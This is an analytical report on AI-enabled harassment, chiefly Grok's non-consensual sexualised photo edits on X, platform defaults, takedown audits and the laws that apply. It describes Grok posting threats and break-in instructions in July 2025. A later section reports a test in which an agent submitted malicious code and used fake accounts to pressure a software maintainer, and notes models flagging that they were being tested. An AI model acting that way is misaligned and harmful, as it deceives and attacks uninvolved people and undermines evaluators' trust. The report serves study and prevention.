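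Open Terms Archive's *Built to fail* argues that almost nobody uses a privacy feature that is optional and hard to find, and that the low use then makes the feature easy for the company to remove. The argument is about encrypted messages on Instagram, but it applies here too.

### The setting on X

X launched its edit button without an opt-out, and some artists swore to leave the platform, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025). In early January, Pretoria News (2026) described settings that stopped Grok from using a person's posts as training data, but these did not stop other users from asking Grok to edit that person's photos. To prevent such edits, people had to make their accounts private, limit who could reply, or stop posting recognisable pictures.

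In early March 2026, users of the iPhone app noticed that the menu for uploading photos and videos had a new switch that blocks Grok from modifying the upload. X and xAI did not announce it, according to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*. Someone already uploading a picture can easily see the switch.

X's option to block Grok from editing photos covers much less than its label suggests. It stops people from tagging Grok in a reply to ask for an edit, but they can still get the same edit in other ways. Halder, in *X Introduces Option to Block Grok From Editing Your Photos*, adds that the switch was missing from the website and did nothing for photos people had already posted. Only the person who uploads a photo can use the switch, so a woman can protect new photos she posts herself but not a photo of her that a former boyfriend posted.

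No figure for how many people use the switch seems to be public. Social Media Today noted that X hadn't promoted it, and suggested that the company might cite it to regulators in the hope of lower fines, which would work even if hardly anyone had turned it on. Fontana and colleagues found NSII both before and after the switch appeared, but they can't tell from their sample whether the people targeted had used the switch.

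If X blocked photo edits by default, people wouldn't need to know about the setting to protect their photos, and artists or comedians who like being remixed could turn editing on. The setting would still reflect the poster's wishes, but that is good enough for selfies, where the poster is the person in the photo.

### Photos taken from other people's posts

X could also have blocked edits of other people's posts without offering a setting. Engadget reported that in April 2026 X moved partway towards this by putting its new photo editor in the window where people write their posts. The placement suggests that the editor is for users' own photos, but it doesn't establish that a photo belongs to the user.

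A block delays honest users and abusers by the same few seconds, so its value depends on how many abusers act on impulse. The rise and fall of the fad on X suggests that many abusers were acting on impulse.

X could make saving and uploading less effective by checking whether a new upload matches a photo another account has posted. Companies have used this kind of matching for years, though mostly to find abusive images after someone has made them.

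### Why StopNCII misses new images

StopNCII, a free service that the British charity SWGfL launched in 2021, is the best-known example for adults. A person who fears someone will share an intimate image of them selects the image on their own phone or computer. The service calculates a hash, a short code that stays the same or nearly the same when someone copies the picture. Only the hash leaves the device. Participating companies check uploaded pictures against it and can remove or block a match.

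Hash matching works well for an existing image that the target has a copy of. It can also stop an AI-made picture from spreading to a second site after the target has found it on the first. But a picture that Grok has just made has no hash on any list, and it differs too much from the target's original photo to match that photo's hash. If another user asks for a slightly different outfit, the target has another new image to report.

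Fontana and colleagues recommend that platforms find a way to identify repeated targeting of the same person, which means recognising the person rather than the file. A platform could do this without face recognition by grouping edits that start from the same source photo, which stays the same while the outputs vary. After one confirmed complaint, it could refuse all further edits of that photo. This would not stop the first image or edits of the person's other photos. Face matching would cover the other photos, but the company would have to scan everyone in every upload to find the few people who had asked for protection.

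### A test with known consent

In all the evidence from X, researchers had to guess who had agreed. A study with volunteers could avoid this. Each volunteer would supply photos of themselves and give one friend permission to edit the photos. The researchers would then send the same request from the volunteer, the friend and a stranger, through every interface the company offers.

A design that works by consent should respond to who is asking, so the test can use a harmless edit, such as changing the colour of a coat, instead of making sexual pictures of anybody. If the company applies its consent rule only to certain edits, the test has to use a mild example of those. The test should measure how often the stranger succeeds and how often the volunteer or the friend fails. A complete ban would stop every stranger but also block every volunteer and friend. X's switch would probably stop strangers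 who tag Grok in a reply but let them through elsewhere. If none of 300 strangers' requests succeeded, the true success rate would very likely be below about 1%.

That test can't show how many people would use a setting or how abusers would respond to it. To find out, X would have to turn its switch on by default for a random half of accounts, then count abusive edits per person pictured rather than per photo. If the protected half suffered nearly as much abuse as the rest, abusers would be finding other photos of the same people, and X would need a rule tied to the face. If they suffered far less, a default that checks only who posted the photo would prevent most of the abuse without a face scan.

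## Whether it matters who sees the output

Someone can make a sexualised picture of a colleague without her consent and never show it to anyone. Supporters of the design view tend to think much of the harm comes from other people seeing such pictures, so they would have Grok send its images only to the user who asked. Supporters of the guardrail view reply that this would hide the abuse without preventing it.

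### What each product shows by default

Standalone chatbots, unlike Grok's account on X, let users choose whether to share what they have made, as AI Forensics points out.

| Product | Who sees a new result | How other people come to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's account on X | Anyone who can see the thread | No further step |
| Grok's website and app | The user | The user creates a share link |
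| ChatGPT | The user | The user creates a share link |
| Meta AI app (2025) | The user | The user posts it to a public feed |
| Sora (until April 2026) | The user, and anyone whose registered likeness is in the video | The user posts it to a public feed |

Keeping content private by default protects people only if they understand what makes it public. In 2025 three companies found that many users did not understand this. One was Meta, whose AI app had a public feed called Discover. By June, reporters were finding medical and legal questions there from people who seemed not to know they had published them. Meta added a warning that users see before posting.

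ChatGPT let people who created a share link tick a box so that search engines could list the chat. After journalists found thousands of these chats through Google in late July, OpenAI withdrew the option and began getting the pages removed from search results.

Grok had no such box. Its share button created a web page that search engines could list, so hundreds of thousands of Grok chats had turned up in search results by August. In June 2026, WIRED's reporters were still able to look through hundreds of these links, according to IBTimes UK.

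These leaks mostly embarrassed the users themselves. Deliberate use of share links matters more for harassment, because an abuser can make a picture in private and send the link to a whole school class without posting on any social network. The target then has to find out that the page exists and ask the AI company to remove it.

### More explicit pictures on Grok's own site

On 7 January 2026, WIRED and AI Forensics reported that people were using Grok's website to make fully pornographic images and videos, far more explicit than the pictures Grok's account posted on X. Conger and colleagues found that X's restrictions that month did not cover the website or the app. The more graphic material therefore stayed available out of public view.

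A chatbot's description of its own rules is poor evidence of what it will do for other users. When Euronews Next asked Grok for a sexual image on 20 January, Grok declined and replied that users could not "reliably generate naked or half-naked images" with it (Desmarais, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*). Yet most of the Grok conversations that AI Forensics had analysed the day before were sexual.

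If people made these images mainly for an audience, abuse might be less common where images were private by default. The material on Grok's site was more explicit than on X, but xAI openly allowed adult content on the site, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of visibility. By contrast, Common Sense Media found that the X account had weaker rules than the app and was more tolerant of stereotypes, abuse and conspiracy theories. xAI set different rules for each interface, which may explain these differences better than the audience does.

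WIRED's June investigation, which found dozens of sexualised deepfakes among those public links, has a similar limit. Grok's site keeps results private by default and hides their creation dates, so the reporters could see only what users had chosen to share and could not tell how much of it was older than the January restrictions. As IBTimes UK describes it, the investigation does not compare the site with X.

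Researchers also told WIRED, without giving figures, that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and that fewer such pictures were appearing on X. The filters could explain the fall in public images, but so could some users moving to the private interfaces.

Hiding output has a serious drawback. If Grok had sent its images privately from the beginning, the people in them could not have complained, journalists would have had little to report, and only xAI would have known the scale. A private default makes everyone depend on the company's monitoring, and xAI's record gives little reason to rely on it.

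### What an audience adds

In Truthdig, Riana Pfefferkorn describes the abuse on X as an attempt to "exert control over women even if you cannot physically reach them". Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (2026) says that non-consensual intimate imagery humiliates its victims and often silences them. Both the control and the silencing depend on the woman finding out, because a picture she doesn't know about can't frighten her into leaving a platform.

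If other people see the output, they can do further harm. Culture Reframed's *The Frequency, Nature, Impact, and Coping Strategies of Nonconsensual Intimate Image Dissemination* summarises a review of research on people whose intimate images were shared without their consent. Many experienced more sexual harassment and abuse as a direct result, particularly when the images appeared on pornographic or dating sites. Some coped by moving home or withdrawing from other people.

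An audience also rewards the abuser and shows others what the tool can do. Experts on online harassment told Conger and colleagues that the spread on X was unique in how public and large it was. On 5 January one woman publicly demanded that a sexualised image of her be deleted "immediately". This was risky, since Julie Yukari's objection a few days earlier had led to more requests for images of her.

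If Grok sent its edits privately, a user who wanted an audience would have to post the picture from his own account. That would make it easier to hold him responsible for publishing it.

A private default would still leave some of the abuse public. When someone replies to a woman's photo with a request to undress her, she and her followers can see the request whether Grok complies, refuses or answers in private. To prevent this, X would have to hide such replies or stop people from requesting edits in other people's threads. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the distress on X came from the requests and how much from the pictures.

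### Harm from a picture nobody posts

A picture that stays on one person's computer can still hurt its subject once she knows about it. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, an essay by a researcher who studies AI-made abuse imagery, describes victims' fear that the pictures will come up whenever someone searches for their name. That fear can begin before anyone has searched. The essay also mentions possible damage to education, careers and romantic relationships.

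Abusers can also threaten people with pictures that they keep private. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) counts threatening to distribute an image as part of the abuse, along with making and distributing it. A former partner can send a fake only to the woman it shows, without a public post or share link, so it makes no difference to her whether the tool he used makes images public by default.

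In these cases the target still fears that other people will see the output, even if nobody ever does. The cases show that real harm remains when outputs are private by default, but they don't show that publication adds little to it. The wider research on victims has the same limitation. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews by McGlynn and others with 75 people, who described isolation, a rupture in their social lives and a sense of threat to their existence. The interviews concerned image-based sexual abuse in general, so they can't show how someone feels about a synthetic picture that nobody else has seen.

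In a survey about AI-made images by Brigham and others, Americans strongly opposed both making and sharing them, especially if they showed sexual acts. The survey is good evidence that people consider making these images wrong, but it didn't measure how badly making them affects the people shown.

Interviews and surveys of victims also can't reach someone who doesn't know that a classmate made a picture of her, looked at it and deleted it. One can believe that the classmate wronged her without believing that her life went any worse. AI Forensics takes roughly this position, arguing that non-consensual images violate a person's autonomy and dignity, and that the crime should not depend on whether anyone made them widely accessible. A company that agrees can't rely on visibility settings and has to stop the picture from being made.

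### Whether X takes the pictures down

Once a picture is public, how long people can see it depends on when it is removed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested removal on X with AI-generated nude pictures of five invented women. They used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts then each posted all five pictures once, making 50 posts.

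X removed none of the posts on its own in the days before the researchers began reporting them. The researchers reported 25 through X's form for non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringements, with similar messages asking for removal.

| | Copyright report | Non-consensual nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed within 21 days | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Average time to removal | About 20 hours | Never removed |
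| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

The 50 reports weren't fully independent, because X seemed to process copyright reports in batches, removing all the pictures of one woman within minutes. The real sample may be closer to five decisions of each kind. Even then, chance would produce such a clean split less than 1% of the time. The most likely explanation is that US copyright law obliged X to act, whereas its nudity policy was not legally binding in 2024.

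The posts averaged about eight views in three weeks, so the audit can't show how X treats a picture that thousands of people are sharing. X also permits consensual adult nudity, and a reviewer could not tell from these pictures that the women had objected. But their objection was explicit in the reports, and X had promised in its policy to act on that.

Copyright claims are a poor remedy for most people targeted with Grok. A woman generally owns the rights to a selfie but not to a photo that a friend took. To file a claim, she must also give X her full name and address, which X passes on to the person who posted the picture. In the researchers' preliminary tests, reporting one copy left identical copies online, even on the same account.

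The audit appeared in 2024, but its results may look newer because University of Michigan School of Information's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* announced it for a conference in October 2026. Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, according to Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026). Nobody seems to have repeated the audit under the new law.

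The closest evidence is Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, which checked the reporting forms on 16 platforms. It found some way to report this material on all of them except Apple's App Store, and X had added an option that names the law. Indicator tested only whether the forms existed, not whether a report led to removal. It also noted that much of this material circulates in private groups, where victims can't see it to report it.

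Removal on X still seemed unreliable in early 2026. On 15 January, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) checked the 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children and found 29 still visible in X posts, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. Grok had posted these at least a week earlier, and a company has the clearest duty to remove images of this kind. If the same share applied to the roughly 23,000 such images that CCDH estimated in total, about 6,600 would still have been up.

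Removing a post did not always remove the image. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH found people could still open images through their direct web addresses after the posts were removed, so anyone who had saved or shared an address could keep using it.

The data that Fontana and colleagues collected in February and March allow a rough estimate for adults too. At the time of the analysis, the 1,526 conversations they confirmed as NSII still had their images, while 1,436 others, abusive or not, had lost theirs. The share of NSII in the sample that was still up is somewhere between about half, if every missing image was NSII, and about 97%, if the missing images were abusive no more often than the rest. The researchers don't say how long after posting they retrieved the images, and many of the targets may never have filed a report.

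Reporting abuse can add to the harm. Li, Kennon and colleagues interviewed 13 adults in the United States between April and August 2025 about reporting intimate images to online platforms. To report, participants had to look at the abusive material again and fit what had happened into narrow categories. Platforms often rejected their reports or did not respond, and sometimes punished the person who reported. Many participants left platforms they had relied on for friendship and support. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these experiences are, but their accounts are consistent with the audit.

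Even a platform that met the 48-hour limit would often act too late to prevent much of the harm to the target. Li, Zhang and colleagues cite research finding that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours. If a woman finds a picture eight hours after Grok posts it and X takes the full 48 hours to remove it, it will have been public for 56 hours, and she and most of its viewers will already have seen it. Faster removal would limit later harassment and ease the fear that the picture will appear in search results, which may last for years. But for the first day or two, only making images private by default or blocking the image can protect her.

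The Techdirt essay calls for platforms to publish data on these removal requests in their transparency reports. The most useful figures would be the time from posting to report and from report to removal, with the number of views at each point. Those would show how much of the audience a removal system prevents from seeing the material. An outside audit would still be necessary, because a company can appear to meet its deadline by rejecting valid reports.

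### How to separate making from showing

Police investigations offer one way to study harm without an audience. When officers find synthetic sexual images on a seized computer, they sometimes tell the people shown in them. Researchers could compare people who learned of an image this way, with no sign that anyone had shared it, with people whose images someone had posted. The two groups would need to be similar in how explicit the images were and how well the victims knew the person who made them. If both groups were equally anxious and withdrawn a year later, publication would matter less than supporters of the design view think. The comparison would be imperfect, since nobody can promise a victim that no copy exists elsewhere.

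On X, researchers could compare women whose pictures Grok edited in public with women targeted by the same kind of request for whom Grok produced no picture. Both groups would have seen the request, so any difference would be due to the image and its audience. They could count how many women in each group stopped posting photos, made their accounts private or left X in the following month. It would also help to know how many people saw each picture. If women withdrew about as often after 20 views as after 20,000, most of the harm would come from the target seeing the picture herself, and quick removal would do little to prevent it.

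X could test how an audience affects abusers by making Grok's image edits private in some countries and leaving them public in others. Assigning whole countries, or at least language groups, would be better than assigning individual users, because users with private results would still see and imitate the public ones. X would count abusive requests in its own logs, including those that produced no public post. A large drop in the countries with private edits would mean that many abusers wanted an audience and gave up without one. If the number of requests barely changed, privacy would have protected people from public humiliation, but Grok would still be making nearly as many pictures of them.

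## Whether the findings hold for text chatbots and AI agents

Nearly all the evidence from X concerns images. A company can remove image editing from a social network without changing the rest of its chatbot, but it can't remove written abuse this way because the same feature writes both threats and fact-checks. Supporters of the guardrail view therefore expect refusals and filters to matter even more for text, and their best example also comes from X.

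### Grok's instructions in July 2025

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the company added instructions to Grok's system prompt that weekend, including one to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was praising Hitler in public replies.

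When users asked about Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and political analyst, Grok posted violent rape fantasies about him and step-by-step instructions for picking the lock on his front door, as the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025) reports. It also helped one user plan a break-in, according to *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025).

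In another thread, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a video screenshot, tagged an X account as hers, and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the recent Texas floods. NPR found what appears to be the same video on TikTok, posted four years before the floods. The tagged account seemed to have no connection to her.

xAI blamed a different change. In a statement quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts*, it said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. The faulty code ran for 16 hours, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI's explanation fits the timing better than the weekend's new lines do, since the outburst came on the 8th, but both may have contributed.

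In July 2025, xAI changed Grok's instructions but not the way people used it. Before and after the update, anyone on X could tag Grok in a thread and get a public reply. That makes this episode cleaner evidence than the following winter, when the product, the publicity and possibly the guardrails all changed within days. Musk's explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

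Czopek also describes how, that May, Grok answered questions about baseball and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had modified the system prompt without authorisation. Users did nothing to provoke the remarks, so the incident shows even more clearly how much a few lines of instructions can change a chatbot's output, although the remarks weren't aimed at particular users.

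### What the public setting contributed

More people may also have been asking for abuse in July. Musk had told users to expect a difference, and NPR found neo-Nazi accounts goading Grok. In Stanford Law School's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to tell like it is*, the law professor Nate Persily asks whether the rants came from many users prodding Grok or from flawed instructions. Nobody seems to have published a count of requests that would settle this. But more requests alone would not explain why Grok complied.

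The threads may have made the replies worse. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the old code made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. Something similar happened in 2016, when Twitter users baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into making racist and antisemitic statements in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. A private chat contains no hostile posts from other people for the chatbot to copy unless the user pastes them in.

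xAI also relied on the product to stop the damage. Grok's public text replies ceased on the Tuesday afternoon, and for a while it produced only images. xAI then froze the account, although people could still talk to Grok privately. The Grok account said the company had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which describes an output filter. If X already had such a filter, it had failed badly.

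The episode therefore supports the guardrail view on what caused the abuse. It also supports the design view on what to do in the first hour, because withdrawing the public replies did not require knowing which instruction was at fault.

Stancil could see what Grok wrote about him. According to the AI Incident Database's *Grok 3*, he reported hundreds of these outputs and kept screenshots, and X later removed some of the posts. The woman in the screenshot was worse off, because she may not have had an X account and had no obvious way to learn about the accusation.

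The only large measurement of Grok's written abuse from that year misses most of this. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 public conversations from March to early October 2025 and ran a toxicity classifier over Grok's replies. It flagged 366 of the replies, or 0.09%. Three people read the flagged replies and found that Grok had rarely been abusive unprompted. Users had typically asked it to play a foul-mouthed character or had sworn at it first.

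That rate suggests Grok rarely wrote toxic replies under its usual instructions. It can't show how bad July was, because the researchers deliberately collected less that month and X had deleted many of the posts. The classifier recorded no threats in seven months, although Stancil alone reported hundreds of violent outputs. Migliarini and colleagues call their figure a conservative lower bound.

### Perplexity on X and Meta AI on Threads

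If a public reply feature were enough to cause mass harassment, other AI accounts with that feature should have caused it too. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs an account on X that people can tag in a thread as they do Grok. The account also makes eight-second videos with sound on request, and users have made some of public figures, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity AI bot now makes videos on X*. The company says it has strong filters.

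There is no record of Perplexity's account producing abuse on the scale that Grok's did. This is mildly encouraging for the guardrail view, since the two accounts share a platform and an audience, and users call them in the same way. However, Perplexity's account may have had too few users to start a fad. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand count 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks to the two accounts between February and September 2025, which made up 7.6% of all interactions with them. That implies about 22 million interactions, most of which were probably with Grok.

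Meta began testing a similar account on Threads, its rival to X, in May 2026. People in Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore could tag Meta AI in public threads, and it also published its own posts, according to The Next Web (2026). Engadget's *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI* reports that the test was still limited to those five countries when Meta extended private chats with the AI to all Threads users.

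In the recorded complaints about Meta AI on Threads, users objected to its presence and to being unable to block the account, not to harassment. In Roya News' *Meta tests new feature on Threads amid user complaints*, a Meta spokesperson says they can mute or hide its replies. That would be poor protection against abuse, because muting an account normally changes only what the person who mutes it sees. A target could stop seeing an insulting reply while everyone else could still read it.

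A small test that has run for a few months can't show that Meta's guardrails would hold if trying to get past them became a fad and users persisted. Fontana and colleagues call for studies that compare AI systems across platforms, which would help show whether the abuse they found is specific to Grok.

### What people use public replies for

Removing an AI account from public threads would also remove a service that many people use for ordinary purposes. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, sampled 41,735 English-language interactions with Grok on X between 15 August and 17 November 2025. A language model sorted each interaction into one or more categories, which four of the researchers had developed by reading smaller samples.

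| Use of Grok in public threads | Share of interactions |
|---|---|
| General information | 51.0% |
| Checking facts | 21.7% |
| Supporting the user's own argument | 18.9% |
| Debating with Grok | 13.5% |
| Opinions and advice | 12.8% |
| Creative requests | 12.4% |

In *Asking Grok* (2026), which covers 169,137 pairs of requests and replies, 54.4% sought fact-checks or context. This is so far from Renault, Mosleh and Rand's 7.6% that no single figure can represent fact-checking on X. The three studies cover different periods and probably define the category differently. In all three, people often use the feature to find out whether something is true.

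Only 0.1% of Grok's posts in the autumn sample contained an image or video. If that was typical, X could have switched off image generation in threads that autumn and kept about 999 of every 1,000 replies. Doing so would have removed more replies by the last week of December, when at least a quarter of posts mentioning Grok asked for an image, but many of those requests were part of the harassment.

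The company has no feature it could remove as easily to stop written abuse. Mei and colleagues found that Grok replied about 13,000 times an hour on average, so a day offline would mean more than 300,000 fewer replies. Switching everything off for a day in July 2025 was reasonable, but doing so permanently would deprive users of a great deal to prevent a kind of abuse that seems to have been rare under Grok's normal instructions and that a better filter could probably have caught.

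The same study found that Grok's public replies typically reached few people, which qualifies the argument that such replies are dangerous because of their audience. Half of the replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, though a few drew far more and raised the average to 147. The posts that started the threads had a median of 39,304 views. Users typically called Grok almost eight hours into a conversation, when most readers had moved on.

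Most public replies, then, are seen by only a handful of people. That small audience is less reassuring when the reply is abusive, because it probably includes the person whose post the reply sits under. The sample also predates the image fad, and sexualised pictures may have spread further than answers about vaccines.

### Fewer insults for people who correct others

Calling an AI into a thread may protect people from harassment. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 replies where people corrected a false claim themselves with 50 where they brought in Grok. The claims covered five contentious topics, such as vaccines and election fraud, with ten replies of each type per topic. Caramancion then looked for personal attacks on the person making the correction over the next 24 hours.

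People who wrote their own corrections received at least one attack in 36 of 50 cases (72%), while those who used Grok received none. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but with only 50 cases, the true rate for Grok could still be about 6%.

It is less clear that Grok caused the difference. Caramancion did not assign people to a method, and those who call on a chatbot may already be milder. The Grok group also included users who had only asked whether a claim was true, and a question gives an opponent less to be angry about than a statement that they are wrong. It would be fairer to compare those questions with similar questions put to another person.

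Some of the hostility may also have moved to Grok, and insults aimed at the chatbot did not count as attacks on the user. In Mei and colleagues' sample, 7.9% of interactions included criticism of Grok, often during an argument with it. It is still an improvement if people insult a machine instead of a stranger, so a company that removed the chatbot's account from threads to prevent harassment could expose some users to more of it.

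### Home addresses and private advice

Some chatbots give out people's addresses even outside public threads. Dupré obtained home addresses from Grok's free website with very little prompting, whereas the four leading chatbots in EPIC's test declined, at least at first. Both tests used ordinary chat windows, so the difference can't be explained by whether replies are public by default. Either the model failed or a filter that should have checked its answer did.

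Refusals suit requests for addresses better than they suit most sexualised edits, because a system can detect when it is about to attach a street address to a private person's name without information about who is asking or why. A rule against doing so would inconvenience someone who wants to mail a wedding invitation, but they can ask a mutual friend for the address. The rule is harder to apply to people who work from home and publish their address for customers.

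A refusal would leave the address online. EPIC's complaint is partly about data brokers, which collect and sell personal details, and a determined stalker can go to them directly. The chatbot saves the stalker the work of searching their sites and figuring out which of several people with the same name is the right one. The person whose address it gives out isn't notified and has no post to report. She can ask the brokers to delete her details, but she would have to think of doing so before anything had happened.

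A milder version of this problem occurs in public threads, where the person targeted can at least find the exchange. In about 3% of the interactions that Mei and colleagues studied, people asked Grok for inside information about X or its users. Some asked about a person in a post, including whether that person had other social media accounts. Such requests were common for adult content, where users wanted to know more about a performer.

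A private chatbot can also encourage a stalker without supplying any facts. In December 2025 US prosecutors charged a Pittsburgh podcaster with stalking more than ten women. According to the indictment, he had called ChatGPT his "therapist" and said it encouraged him to continue the podcast on which he talked about women he was harassing. This is his own account, so it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaved.

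If this account of events is accurate, the model failed by agreeing too readily, and a filter would probably have done little to help. Advice to ignore critics and keep recording is harmless for nearly every podcaster. It was dangerous here only because of what this podcaster was doing, which might be apparent from months of conversations but not from a single message. A review of the user's whole chat account would have had a better chance of detecting the danger. The women could not complain to OpenAI about chats they couldn't see.

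Common Sense Media found a similar weakness in Grok when it tested the chatbot with teen accounts. Grok elaborated on harmful thinking and built on users' delusions without being prompted to. The testers did not pose as stalkers, but a chatbot that reinforces whatever a user believes can do harm when that user believes a stranger loves him.

### Bots that imitate real people

Some services let users build a chatbot with its own name, picture and personality, then publish it for others to talk to. On Character.AI, one of the largest, somebody made a bot of Jennifer Ann Crecente, a teenager murdered in 2006, with her name and yearbook photo. Her father discovered it in October 2024 through an automatic alert for her name. The company removed the bot after the family complained publicly, and said the bot had broken its rules against impersonation.

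In this case the product interface failed first, because it let a stranger publish a bot under a real person's name without asking anyone and left her family to find it. There was no obvious reason for the model to refuse, since a friendly conversation in the voice of a teenage girl looks the same whether or not the girl was real.

Meta's services had problems with both product design and model refusals. In August 2025 Reuters found dozens of flirtatious bots impersonating celebrities, including Taylor Swift, on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Users had made many of them with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee had made at least three. Some insisted that they were the real person, and some produced intimate pictures of the celebrity on request. Allowing the bots was a product decision, while the pictures were a failure of the model or its filters. Meta deleted about a dozen of the bots shortly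 before Reuters published its story.

Celebrities have lawyers and staff who can find such bots and demand their removal. A private individual may not think to search a public directory for her own name, and if she does, she won't find bots that their makers have kept private. Companies also can't easily block bots of ordinary people by name, because thousands of women may be called Sarah Jones and most bots with that name will depict none of them.

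In the most alarming case, a Massachusetts man agreed in early 2025 to plead guilty to stalking a university professor over several years. Prosecutors said he had used two chatbot services to create bots that posed as her, held sexual conversations with users, and invited them to her home. An output filter could have looked for street addresses. Keeping new bots private until someone had reviewed them would have protected her even if the filter had missed an address. Once the bots were public, she could find out about them only if a user told her or a stranger came to her door.

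### Agents that act without an abusive request

In all these cases a person wanted something from the chatbot, even if it was only encouragement. An AI agent, a model that can take actions such as browsing, running code and opening accounts, may harass someone while pursuing a different goal. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes an example in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

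In July 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment.

Using several false identities to wear someone down is a familiar form of harassment. Unusually, the agent here seems to have done it to complete its task, not because a person asked for it. Threatening users with bans or prosecution can't deter abuse that no user intended. A filter that checks only the opening request may also miss such abuse, so the model or a monitor has to judge each action as the agent works.

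The institute replayed the scenario to see what would change the model's behaviour. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the institute asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. In the Reuters photo tests, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every request when reporters mentioned a lack of consent. Mythos 5 had comparable information about its target and attacked anyway. Tests that only ask a model about harassment may therefore do little to predict what it will do during a long task.

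Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. Their output also more often included statements that they were being tested, so some of the improvement might not carry over to real work. The original test ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't show how often a product on sale would attack.

Without internet access, the model could not have reached the maintainer. A less drastic rule would let an agent read websites freely but require a person's approval before it opened an account or contacted a stranger. That rule works even if the model's judgement is bad, which is the main appeal of product design in the narrow sense. But the rule would slow down agents that send hundreds of routine messages, and people who approve hundreds of messages a day may stop reading them.

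A maintainer in this position can see the accounts and report them to the site that hosts the project. But the accounts appear to belong to several annoyed strangers, and nothing on them has to show that one AI system runs them all. If sites required an AI agent's accounts to name the person or company operating it, the target would at least know whom to ask to switch the agent off.

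## Who is responsible for each layer

A woman who finds a sexualised picture of herself under her own post on X could blame the company that built the image model, the one that made it available in the thread, the one that published the picture, or the app store that supplied the app. With Grok, the same owner filled every role except the last. The law still treats these roles separately, and each role's duties differ between the European Union, Britain and the United States.

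| Role | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | AI Act, including its nudification ban (AI Office or national authorities) | Data protection law (Information Commissioner's Office) | No specific federal duty for images of adults; state law and private lawsuits |
| Deployer | AI Act, but only for deliberate misuse (AI Office or national authorities) | Online Safety Act, if the AI is part of a platform or search service (Ofcom) | No specific federal duty for images of adults; state law and private lawsuits |
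| Host platform | Digital Services Act (European Commission, for the largest) | Online Safety Act (Ofcom) | Take It Down Act (Federal Trade Commission) |
| App store | Digital Services Act (European Commission, for the largest) | Outside the Online Safety Act's content duties | The stores' own rules |

### Laws written for other people's content

Most platform law assumes that users make the content and companies store it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) generally protects a platform from liability for users' posts if it promptly removes illegal ones after someone reports them. Just Security argues that this arrangement fails when the platform's own AI makes the picture. Removing the picture and punishing the user doesn't stop the same system from producing another within seconds, so the work of removal grows with the number of pictures.

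Just Security's comparison with a product defect draws on areas of law that recognise harm from how a system works as well as from one person's wrongful act. For example, a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design even though a customer was using the product when it caused harm.

The companies' own terms follow the older model of holding users responsible. AI Forensics notes that under xAI's terms, users "own and are responsible for" what the AI produces. But a chatbot's owner can act before a picture exists, unlike a platform's moderators, who deal with posts that are already up.

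The argument is right about removal rules but less convincing about platform law as a whole. The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own features, and that duty applies no matter who made the picture. Just Security expected in January 2026 that much of the effective regulation would come from existing laws rather than new ones about AI. By December the EU had a new ban on nudification systems, while its main case against X under the DSA was still undecided.

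### The EU's nudification ban

The ban was part of a package that also postponed some of the AI Act's other rules. Members of the European Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans anyone from marketing, supplying or using an AI system that makes or alters "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person "engaged in sexually explicit activities", without consent. The consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A separate clause bans systems that make child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

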